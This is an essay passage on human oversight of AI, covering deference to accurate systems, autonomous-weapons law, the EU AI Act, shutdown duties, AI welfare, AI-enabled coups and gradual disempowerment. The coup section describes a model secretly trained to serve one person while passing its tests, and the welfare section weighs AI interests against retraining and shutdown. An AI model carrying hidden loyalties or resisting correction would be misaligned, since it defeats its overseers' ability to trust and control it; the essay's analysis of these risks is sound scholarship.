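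Some errors are visible only across many cases, so improving the reviewer's screen will not help her find them. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they could not have known this. Another program chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program passed over many Black patients who needed help. A nurse who compared each score with the patient's past bills would have found nothing wrong.

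For problems like these, people need to review the policy rather than individual decisions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the hiring and lending experiment, calls for a shift from relying on individual overseers to checking the whole system, including its results. An auditor who finds that the formula is wrong can correct thousands of decisions at once, but is less able to help a patient the program has just turned away.

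### Deferring to a more accurate system

Human oversight is harder to defend when a system is more accurate than the experts who check it. Suppose a system diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and a doctor 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each diagnosis is a yes or no, they will disagree on 260 of every 1,000 patients. The system will be right in 180 of these cases and the doctor in 80. A doctor who wants to be right as often as possible therefore seems to have good reason to defer to the system whenever they disagree.

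Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects AI preemptionism, the view that an overseer should replace her own reasons with the verdict of a more reliable AI system instead of weighing the two together. The argument for preemptionism is that mixing in her less reliable judgment would only lower her accuracy. Lange objects that the system may not have considered everything she knows, and its good record makes people assume that it has. It also doesn't hesitate or look unsure, as a human expert might when a question is beyond his expertise. If it gives no reasons, she is left without any, because she has set aside her own.

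An example from the psychologist Paul Meehl illustrates Lange's first objection. A very reliable formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema on Friday. Someone who has just learned that the man has broken his leg should ignore the formula this time.

Lange proposes that people should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider their deference if

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
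- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Someone has to judge whether any of these exceptions applies, so Lange concludes that there must be a human arbiter. This case for human control doesn't depend on moral or political values, since the arbiter's role is to help get the answer right. Lange also hopes that experts who keep looking for exceptions will keep their skills.

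People too often think they have found a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the system lacks. Overrides improve on the system only if they are right more often than wrong, and the reviewer of the 10,000 decisions was right in only 80 of her 178 overrides. Lange argues that known bias is one reason to withhold deference, but the professionals in the hiring experiment who knew their system was biased followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. An auditor can test a system for bias and for use outside its proper area before anyone relies on it, but often only someone dealing with the case can know a new fact about a particular patient or applicant. Lange's argument therefore supports an arbiter who looks for facts the system lacks better than it supports one who repeats the system's work.

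Lange also thinks that few of today's systems meet the standard for deference, and that some narrow medical-imaging tools come closest. Where nobody has shown that a system is more accurate than the experts, the argument for deferring to it does not apply.

### Reasons other than accuracy

People may want a human overseer even if she corrects no errors. She can explain a decision and answer for it, which avoids a responsibility gap, and she can keep the service going when the computers fail. Some think a human should make any decision to imprison someone, however well a machine would do it. Many patients and applicants want a human second opinion. The experiments on accuracy didn't test any of these reasons, so they don't count against them.

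But, as Davidovic argues, different purposes call for different arrangements. A hospital that wants doctors who can manage without AI has to have them regularly diagnose patients without it, not just approve its diagnoses. An agency that wants someone to answer for its decisions needs an official who understands the system and has time to read the file. If she also makes the decisions slightly less accurate, as in the example with 218 errors, the agency should admit that 18 more people get wrong decisions in exchange for the other benefits.

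An institution can often reduce the drawbacks of human review by letting people request it instead of reviewing every case. A woman who loses her benefits because her records were mixed up with those of someone with the same name needs an official who will listen, check and change the decision. That official doesn't need to have reviewed everyone else's case. Such a system still fails people who don't know that they can appeal or are too ill to try, and hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their own favour.

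## Can human control be written into law?

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People have to secure their control before the attack because an appeal can't undo it, as it can a mistaken decision to stop someone's benefits. Governments have been discussing how to secure that control since 2014, which makes weapons the longest-running test of whether law can require human control.

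The laws of war already apply to these weapons. As the Turkish news site Anews explains, armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Governments disagree about whether to add a binding rule on human control.

### A phrase that almost everyone could accept

In 2013 the British government was promising that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, a small British campaign group, asked what this meant, since someone who switches on a machine and walks away has had some control over it. The group called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

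The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a UN researcher's explanation that "control" is more precise than talk of a human in the "loop" and less passive than "judgment", while "meaningful" draws attention to the quality of the control. The phrase also suited people who opposed autonomous weapons for different reasons. Some thought that machines couldn't tell soldiers from civilians, some that letting a machine decide who dies is wrong however well it chooses, and some that nobody would be held responsible for its mistakes. Denmark said that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and by November 2015 nine states wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons.

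The objections to autonomous weapons call for different rules. Better sensors might solve the problem of machines making mistakes, but they wouldn't answer the objection that machines should never decide who dies. Anyone who defined "meaningful human control" would have had to choose between these objections, and would probably have lost some of the phrase's supporters. Philosophers later proposed the tracking and tracing conditions, but these apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines, so they are hard to turn into a treaty article.

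The United States prefers to speak of human judgment rather than human control. A 2012 Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have argued that manual control can make a weapon less accurate, and that what matters is whether the weapon does what its commander intended. Suppose a missile is 20 seconds from a ship, and the captain has already switched the ship's defensive gun to automatic after checking that no friendly aircraft are nearby. She has exercised judgment, though she hasn't controlled the individual shot in any ordinary sense.

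That is a good reason not to require a human to approve every shot. But "appropriate" can be interpreted to allow any weapon. If fighting speeds up until nobody has time to think, a commander can say that very little judgment is now appropriate. Negotiators in Geneva tried to combine the two formulas, and according to ThePrint their draft asked for "context appropriate human judgment and control".

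### What a rule can specify

A treaty can protect human control without defining it, by limiting how much the person who activates an autonomous weapon leaves to the machine. That person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where, and the less she knows, the less her decision controls the result.

One way to write human control into law is to restrict the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack. A weapon that attacks only military radar is much less likely to kill civilians than one that attacks any moving vehicle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or have effects nobody can predict, and to limit the rest.

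Limits on area and duration also help. Suppose a weapon's sensor would mistake an average of one civilian vehicle for a target in every 50 square kilometres each hour. If the weapon searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour, it will misidentify an average of 0.1 vehicles (10 × 0.5 / 50). If it searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours, the average rises to 20. A commander can also look over the smaller area just before the attack, but she can't know who will drive through the larger one over the next ten hours.

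Predictability is harder to write into law, because a weapon that works as expected in a desert may not do so in a town. A rule could still require tests in conditions like those of the weapon's intended use, and new tests whenever its software changes. Deactivation is hard to guarantee because stopping a weapon in flight requires a radio link, which an enemy may jam. The rule should probably also require the weapon to abort by itself when it loses contact or runs out of time. The Pentagon's directive already has a similar requirement that a weapon stop or get an operator's input if it can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended.

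Governments have put numbers on such limits before. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The United States, Russia and China all accepted these limits. A mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, since its target is whoever steps on it. Testers can count the mines that fail to destroy themselves, but it is harder to test whether a drone will recognise a surrendering soldier.

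The same forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has tried to write rules for autonomous weapons. The convention is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In August the ICRC (2026) urged governments not to narrow their experts' draft definition of an autonomous weapon, because every later provision depended on it, and the definition survived. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the experts' final text, adopted on 5 September, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

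Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the two countries also removed a requirement that a person check certain AI-chosen targets before a strike. The experts therefore kept the general principle but gave up many of the details that would have helped an outsider tell whether an army was following it. The Pentagon's own directive may not keep those details either. Xinhua (2026), also citing the Post, reports that in June President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, and that the government hadn't published it by late September.

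### The Review Conference of November 2026

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that the conference launch treaty negotiations. By September, 70 of the treaty's 128 parties wanted to negotiate, and in October 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. But the conference decides by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal.

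Russia used this power from the first day, when it objected to the agenda. In Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, which draws on reports by Politico and NPR, Russia also kept observers out, and the other countries carried on informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal changed as its supporters tried to win the two countries over:

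| Time | What countries would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

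Løvold writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but the conference's Swiss president confirmed part of this account. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, he told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

Reports differ about how far other countries shared these objections. Diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding ones. According to RBC-Ukraine (2026), the Guardian reported that France and Germany were among the states that wanted a non-binding agreement, and that diplomats thought the Americans were seeking consensus while the Russians were deliberately wasting time. China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, so military strength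 alone doesn't explain the division.

Some delegates thought that the existing laws of war were enough. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that the major powers also want fewer limits on developing these weapons. They have a serious practical argument. Two drones can look identical although one waits for a human's approval and the other doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second. A government that obeyed a ban on the second kind might lose the use of its drones whenever the enemy jammed their radio links, without knowing whether the enemy was obeying the ban too. This is a strong argument against requiring approval for every strike, but a weaker one against limits on targets, area and time, which an army can build into a drone so that they still apply when it loses its link.

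The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. They will then recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to a second report by Anews. The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, complained that governments had agreed only to keep talking "for the 14th year".

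The mandate is formally a small step forward, because the experts' previous task was only to list the elements of an instrument. But decisions still require consensus, so any party can block a binding result in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could leave this forum. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, notes that Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of its parties, at least 65, call a negotiating conference. Supporters could also turn to the UN General Assembly. When the 1996 protocol on landmines stopped short of a ban, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate one elsewhere, and they finished in about 14 months. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European countries have recently withdrawn because they fear Russia. A majority can therefore agree on a treaty quickly, but it might not bind the countries whose weapons worry them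 most.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union avoided this dispute by leaving weapons out. Its AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to systems that serve only military purposes. It does apply to "high-risk" systems in civilian life, such as those that sort job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. Article 14 deals with human oversight of these systems in five paragraphs:

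1. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.
2. The purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.
3. The oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider builds in some measures and specifies others for the organisation that uses the system.
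4. As far as appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or similar procedure.
5. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers may exempt the police and border authorities where they consider this disproportionate.

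The stop function has to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", which is better than requiring only an off switch. A recruiter can simply close a program that ranks applicants, but cutting the power to a program that controls a city's traffic lights might cause crashes. A safe state in that case might be every light flashing amber. Engineers therefore have to work out in advance what should happen after a stop.

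Another article requires the organisation that uses a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Companies that break these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An inspector can easily check whether a stop button exists, but not whether an overseer "remains aware" of automation bias. A company might meet that requirement with an on-screen warning, although warnings did little to help the professionals who used a biased system in the hiring and lending experiment. The two-person rule is more precise, but the second check adds little if the same misleading photograph fools both people.

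Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed weren't ready. The complaint was reasonable, because words like "effectively" mean little to an engineer without a standard. The delay means that Article 14 provides no evidence yet about whether a legal duty of oversight works.

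### A duty to be able to stop

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a narrower duty, SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to describe in advance when it would use this power, and to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who were training such models.

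The words "under the developer's control" matter because a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. A duty that covered those copies would have amounted to a ban on publishing large models. Legislators excluded those copies, which made the duty possible to meet but less useful against a model that had already spread.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. Neither objection was really about shutdown, but SB 53, the successor he signed a year later, doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models. It does require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, including a loss of control that kills or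 injures someone.

### When a company writes the rule

Where no law requires human control, a supplier can require it by contract. Anthropic supplied its models to the US military on terms that prohibited their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the defence department demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement, though he didn't rule out such weapons in the future. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

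The department had a point, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier's chief executive, and an army can't easily plan around limits that a company might change. But "any lawful purpose" is only as strict as the law, and no American law forbids fully autonomous weapons. The main restraint is the department's own directive, which it can rewrite. The contract also left much unspecified. Fakti.bg, citing the Washington Post, reports that the military used Anthropic's AI to help find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Even if people approved every strike, so that no weapon was fully autonomous, they may have had very little time to think about each one.

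### Who settles what the words mean

Legislators have been most successful with duties that an outsider can check, such as using mines that stop working after 120 days or having two people confirm a match. They have found it much harder to require good judgment. Vague terms can still work in law, though. Negligence law has long required people to take "reasonable care", which is no clearer than "meaningful human control". That standard works because courts have applied it to thousands of accidents, and drivers and doctors can learn a little more from each judgment about what it requires.

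The meaning of "effective" oversight in the AI Act could become clearer once European regulators and courts start hearing cases. There is no comparable process for weapons. Armies keep the details of their strikes secret, few cases reach a judge, and the governments that would have to obey a rule also decide what it means. Vague wording is therefore a greater risk in a weapons treaty than in the AI Act, and explicit limits on targets, area and time matter more.

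## Is human control always good, and who should hold it?

When Anthropic and the American defence department fell out over military AI in early 2026, each could claim to be defending human control, since a general who decides how to use a model and a chief executive who sets limits on that use are both human. Which of them should have the last word depends partly on why human control matters.

### Three reasons to want control

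Most writers on AI treat control as a means to safety, but Nyholm thinks this leaves something out. Suppose a machine that takes orders from no one runs a city better than any council could. The buses are punctual, fewer people die in fires, and the machine never makes a serious mistake. If control is only a means to safety, the residents have lost nothing, since they are safer than before.

Many people would feel that the residents no longer governed themselves. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind and the slave could do nothing about it. The residents are in much the same position. Martha Nussbaum counts control over one's environment, including the right to take part in politics, among ten capabilities that belong to a dignified life.

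Control may also be good in itself. Audiences admire the gymnast Simone Biles for her control over her body, and they would admire it even if it had no further use. Kant counted self-control as part of a person's inner worth, but he thought its goodness depended on having a good will, since self-control makes a scoundrel more dangerous. People can also want too much control, and "control freak" is a pejorative term for those who do.

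These reasons lead to different conclusions about the city. Someone who cares only about safety should let the machine run the city. Someone who cares about self-government could let the machine run the buses, provided residents can replace it and overrule it on larger questions. As machines become more reliable, safety becomes a weaker reason for keeping people in charge, but self-government remains just as strong a reason because a more capable machine is also harder to overrule.

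### A new control problem

The old control problem is that people might lose control of their machines. Nyholm's "new control problem" is to determine when complete control over a machine is unambiguously good. He thinks the answer depends on who controls whom or what. Control over a simple tool is useful, and control over oneself is often admirable, but control over another adult is usually wrong.

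Some control over AI could count as self-control. If an AI system pursues only its user's goals, the user may be acting through it, much as people think with the help of a notebook. Losing control of the system would then be a failure of self-control, like getting drunk and losing control of a car. Nyholm extends this to organisations, so that a hospital or a police force shows a kind of virtue when it keeps its AI under control.

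Calling control over AI "self-control" is most convincing when the people who direct the system are also the people it affects, which limits how far the idea extends to organisations. A police force that closely controls its face-recognition system may be controlling itself, but it is also using the system to control other people. Those people may be glad that the force is disciplined and still object to what it does.

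At the other extreme, a machine might be a person or represent one. Nyholm calls this a control dilemma, because losing control of such a machine could be dangerous, but controlling it could be wrong. He doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, so he is more interested in robots that only look and behave like people. When Elon Musk presented the Tesla Bot in 2021, he promised that it would be friendly, weak enough to overpower and slow enough to run away from. The Tesla Bot had no face, but "Erica", a robot built by Hiroshi Ishiguro, closely resembles a real woman. Nyholm thinks that wanting complete control over a robot like her would symbolise one person's complete control over another, which he considers bad.

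One objection is that controlling Erica can't wrong her because she feels nothing. Nyholm agrees that it wouldn't wrong her, but he replies that treating a symbol badly can be objectionable even if the symbol feels nothing, as when attacking a humanlike robot glamourises violence against people.

Another objection is that controlling people isn't always wrong. Employers, teachers and generals all direct other people, so a robot under someone's control might symbolise an ordinary job. Nyholm already accepts that control over a child can be good, and he objects to complete control over a moral equal. An employer may tell an accountant which accounts to check, but not what to believe or whom to marry. A robot's owner can wipe its memory, change its goals, sell it and switch it off, and no decent employer has that power over anyone. So the objection shows that limited control over a humanlike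 robot may be harmless, but it doesn't show that owning one is harmless.

The symbolic argument is still fairly weak. A shop-window mannequin represents a human being, and the window dresser has complete control over it, but nobody minds. Nyholm could answer that a mannequin doesn't act like a person, and that the display of obedience is what troubles people. That seems right, but it means the objection depends on how people see the robot, which may change as they get used to it.

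Nyholm's practical advice is easier to accept. He thinks engineers should avoid building humanlike robots unless they have a strong reason to, as with Kaspar, a robot used in therapy for autistic children. A warehouse robot, for example, doesn't need a face to lift boxes. If a company does build a humanlike robot, the symbolism is a poor reason to leave out the off switch, though it may be a reason to change the robot's appearance.

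### If machines had interests of their own

A machine with interests of its own would raise a more serious problem, whatever it looked like. Engineers isolate AI systems, test them in fake situations to see whether they misbehave, inspect their internal workings, retrain them to change their goals, and delete them. Doing the same to a person would mean confining, deceiving, spying on, brainwashing and killing them.

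Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims make this comparison in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025) and conclude that the tension is moderately strong. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, calls the tension the sharpest idea in the literature. It also reports estimates of at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI existed in 2025 and a 50% chance that it will exist by 2050. These estimates are little more than educated guesses, because there is no agreed test for machine consciousness.

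A system may not need to be conscious to be harmed, since on some theories of well-being, frustrating someone's desires is bad for them whether or not they feel anything. *AI welfare risks* argues that near-future systems may have welfare, and that restricting their behaviour or training them by reward and punishment could harm them. The simplest solution would be never to build a system that might matter morally. *AI alignment versus AI ethical treatment* (2025) doubts that this is realistic, and warns that the option may not remain available for long.

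Some conflicts between safety and AI welfare may be avoidable. *Understand, align, cooperate* claims that many of the best ways of protecting AI systems also protect people. Tools that show what is happening inside a model could reveal a plan to deceive, and could also reveal distress, if models have it. If a system wants to do what people ask, they are also less likely to frustrate its desires.

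But giving a machine convenient desires may itself be a way of mistreating it. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious space probe designed to want, above all, to fly into the Sun for science. The probe goes gladly, but it still seems wrong to have created someone whose greatest wish is to die for other people's research. If that is right, a machine's contentment doesn't prove that its makers have treated it well.

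Even a small chance that AI systems have interests could bear on whether people should give up control of them. People certainly have interests, but a company may run a million copies of a model. If there is a 4.5% chance that every copy has interests and otherwise none does, the expected number of copies with interests is 45,000.

Giving up human control might not help AI systems. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact?* discusses the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that an AI takeover could be even worse for their welfare than human rule. A system that seized power might run the many others purely as tools, so people who worry about AI welfare can't assume that it would share their concern.

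The two mistakes also differ in how easily people could correct them. If people keep control and later learn that their machines have interests, they can start treating the machines better, although they can't undo past harm. If they give up control and later learn that the machines had no interests, or had hostile aims, they may be unable to regain it.

This is a good argument for keeping control for now. But slave owners also said that freedom should come later, and those who profit from control are poor judges of when to relax it. People who rely on the argument should keep looking for evidence about machines' interests and meanwhile take precautions that require little sacrifice. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. If a model does have interests,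 switching it off while keeping its weights looks more like putting it to sleep than killing it, and keeping the weights doesn't make the model any harder to switch off.

### Seizing power with obedient machines

Human control can go wrong even if machines have no interests, because a perfectly obedient machine will obey a tyrant. Would-be tyrants have always needed human helpers, who can refuse orders or expose the plot. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership sent tanks into Moscow, but officers of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If each person in a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, a plot of 300 people stays secret only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), while a plot of ten stays secret about 90% of the time.

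Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could make the helpers unnecessary. Once machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and hackers, a small group could get command of them in several ways:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with machines that answer to him personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. It passes its tests, the army installs it, and it may help to build the same loyalty into its successors.
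- **Exclusive access.** A few people at a company or in a government have a far more capable system than anyone else, and set many copies of it to work on weapons, cyberattacks and political strategy before outsiders know that it exists.

The group then uses its machines to take over, and it no longer needs the people who would once have refused to take part. The machines may still be under excellent human control by the standards engineers apply to a device, doing exactly what their commanders want and stopping whenever they are told to.

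A coup by ten people is unlikely in the near future. No army can yet fight without soldiers, and a new regime would need factories, banks and trading partners, while its rivals may have AI too. But a group would become far more dangerous even if machines only reduced the number of reliable supporters it needed from 3,000 to 30.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup, and outsiders to check those systems for secret loyalties. This creates a difficulty for anyone who thinks control means obedience. Suppose a president loses an election, alleges fraud and orders the army's drones to surround the buildings where officials are counting votes. His lawyers say the order is legal, but his opponents call it a coup. Drones that obey would help him carry out what may be a coup, but if engineers had built them to refuse, the engineers would have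 decided a constitutional question in advance.

Letting machines refuse the president's orders, but never act against him on their own initiative, would reduce the difficulty. He could still surround the buildings, but he would have to persuade enough soldiers to do it, which would preserve the protection that saved the Russian parliament in 1991. But this arrangement would also slow legitimate orders in a real emergency.

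Measures against coups can also be misused. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* raises the possibility, without endorsing it, that leaders who fear an AI-enabled coup will put their own allies in charge of AI companies. Simply giving everyone the same powerful systems does not help either. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, argues that as strong hacking abilities spread, fewer people are needed to cause serious political disruption. Wide access avoids a monopoly, which would make it easier for the monopolist to seize power, but it also makes it easier for small groups to cause chaos that somebody else could exploit.

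### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power with no plot and no disobedient machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains how. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.
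2. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at many of these tasks, and organisations that go on using people fall behind those that don't.
3. Institutions therefore need people less, and have less reason to serve them.
4. The changes reinforce one another. Companies that earn their money with machines lobby for laws that suit them, and new laws and machine-made culture make the next replacement easier.
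5. People eventually have too little influence left to reverse the process.

Suppose that taxes on wages provide 60% of a government's revenue. A general strike then threatens most of that revenue, so the government has to negotiate. Forty years later, machines do most of the work and taxes on wages provide 5%. The strikers may be just as numerous and angry, but the government can wait because it loses little revenue.

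Unlike a seizure of power, this process may have no culprit, since each owner may have complete control over his own machines and replace his staff for ordinary commercial reasons. Winner described the same drift, but here institutions may no longer need the people who adapt to them. *Position*, a conference paper by Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to companionship. People who turn to machines for friendship may also depend less on one another, which would make it harder for them to organise.

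Pensioners seem to be a counterexample, because they do little paid work but politicians still court them for their votes. If the law protects people's votes and property, perhaps they can lose their jobs without losing their influence. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, and many of those workers are pensioners' children and expect to retire themselves. Pensioners' votes also matter only because officials and soldiers accept election results.

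States that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison, since they need little from most of their citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its people less, and that building them beforehand matters a great deal. But Norway still needs teachers, police and soldiers, so its example is not a test of the full argument.

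Optimists also expect AI to help people defend themselves. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, it could warn them that a new law would take away their influence and help them oppose it. This would help, but a worker whose adviser tells her that she is losing bargaining power may still be unable to regain it. Rich people might also have much better advisers. If a few shareholders keep control while everyone else loses it, most people will have been disempowered, even though humanity as a whole has not.

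*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reasonably criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. Advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, which a society in deep trouble may be unable to sustain. A crisis could stop the process halfway and give people a chance to change course, although the crisis itself would be painful. The early steps of the argument are plausible only if machines become cheaper than people across most kinds of work, and the final step, that the loss becomes permanent, is much less certain.

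### Companies, voters and divided control

Both dangers bear on who should hold control. Developers have the strongest practical claim, since they know their systems best and can stop them fastest. But they profit from the systems they would have to restrain, and the public can't vote them out. Even their internal checks may fail. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days.

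The board's formal authority had little effect without the staff's cooperation. The staff had power because the company couldn't operate without them. As AI does more of the work of building AI, employees will lose some of that power and be less able to resist either a reckless executive or a cautious board.

Democratic control means that the people who live with a technology can decide, usually through elected representatives, what others may do with it, and can change their minds. It fits the self-government argument for human control better than any other arrangement. Voters don't have to understand neural networks to decide whether the police may use face recognition, just as they don't have to understand engines to set a speed limit. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried a more direct method, asking roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a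 chatbot. This consulted the public but didn't give it control, because Anthropic chose the question and could have ignored the answers.

Elected governments can abuse AI too. A majority can use it against a minority, and a president who commands obedient machines may be able to stay in office without winning the next election. Gradual disempowerment would leave elections in place but make them easier to ignore. Democratic control therefore needs some safeguards against elected officials.

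Dividing control is the traditional protection against misuse. Suppose three independent bodies, such as a company, a regulator and a court, oversee a dangerous AI system, and each has a 10% chance of wanting to misuse it. The chance of misuse is about 27% if any one of them can use the system alone, but 0.1% if all three must agree. Any one of them should be able to stop the system, however. If each body would order a stop in 90% of emergencies, the stop succeeds 99.9% of the time when one order is enough, but only about 73% of the time when all three must agree.

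It makes sense to require several bodies to approve starting something dangerous, but to let any one of them stop it. The power to stop can also be abused, for instance by a regulator who shuts down a company to please its rival. It would limit the damage if a stop lapsed after a few days unless a second body confirmed it. None of this works if the bodies aren't independent, for example if a president controls the regulator, the judges and the company's directors by appointing them all.

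Divided control is also slower, and governments that fear a foreign rival may refuse to share control. Dividing it works better for decisions that can wait a day, such as whether to give a new model access to military networks, than for urgent ones, such as how to respond to a cyberattack under way. For urgent decisions, a legislature can set limits beforehand, let an operator act within them, and have someone else examine the records afterwards.

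For now, even if a country puts its AI companies under fully democratic control, billions of people elsewhere who are affected by those companies have no control over them. A nurse in Kenya may lose her job to an American model, or lose her savings to someone who misuses it, but she cannot vote in the United States. Her own government can ban the model or set conditions for using it, but this gives her little protection if the harm reaches her over the internet or through the world economy. An international body could represent her, but voters would have less influence over it, and it might give dictators a say in the rules.

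## Human control in public attitudes to AI risk

A nurse in Kenya who loses her savings to someone using an American AI model has suffered from a risk that other people chose for her. Most people tolerate such risks much less readily than risks they choose themselves. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure the difference. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure to various activities and compared them with the money people spent on each activity or gained from it. He concluded that, for similar benefits, the public accepts roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, than from things nobody can easily avoid, such as the electricity supply.

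Starr inferred what people accept from what they already put up with, which is a weak guide. Many smokers at the time didn't know how dangerous smoking was, and others couldn't stop. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues instead asked volunteers to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new each was, how well scientists understood it and how far people could control it. As Slovic explains in *Perception of Risk* (1987), the ratings formed two main clusters. One, which he called dread, combined lack of control with the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The other covered how new, hard to observe and poorly understood a hazard was.

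The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings mostly followed the number of deaths per year, put it 20th.

Advanced AI would probably score highly on both clusters. But nuclear reactors and advanced AI are frightening for several reasons, so researchers can't tell from ratings alone how much of the fear comes from lack of control. To find out, they have to vary the amount of control and keep everything else the same.

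### A small adjustment

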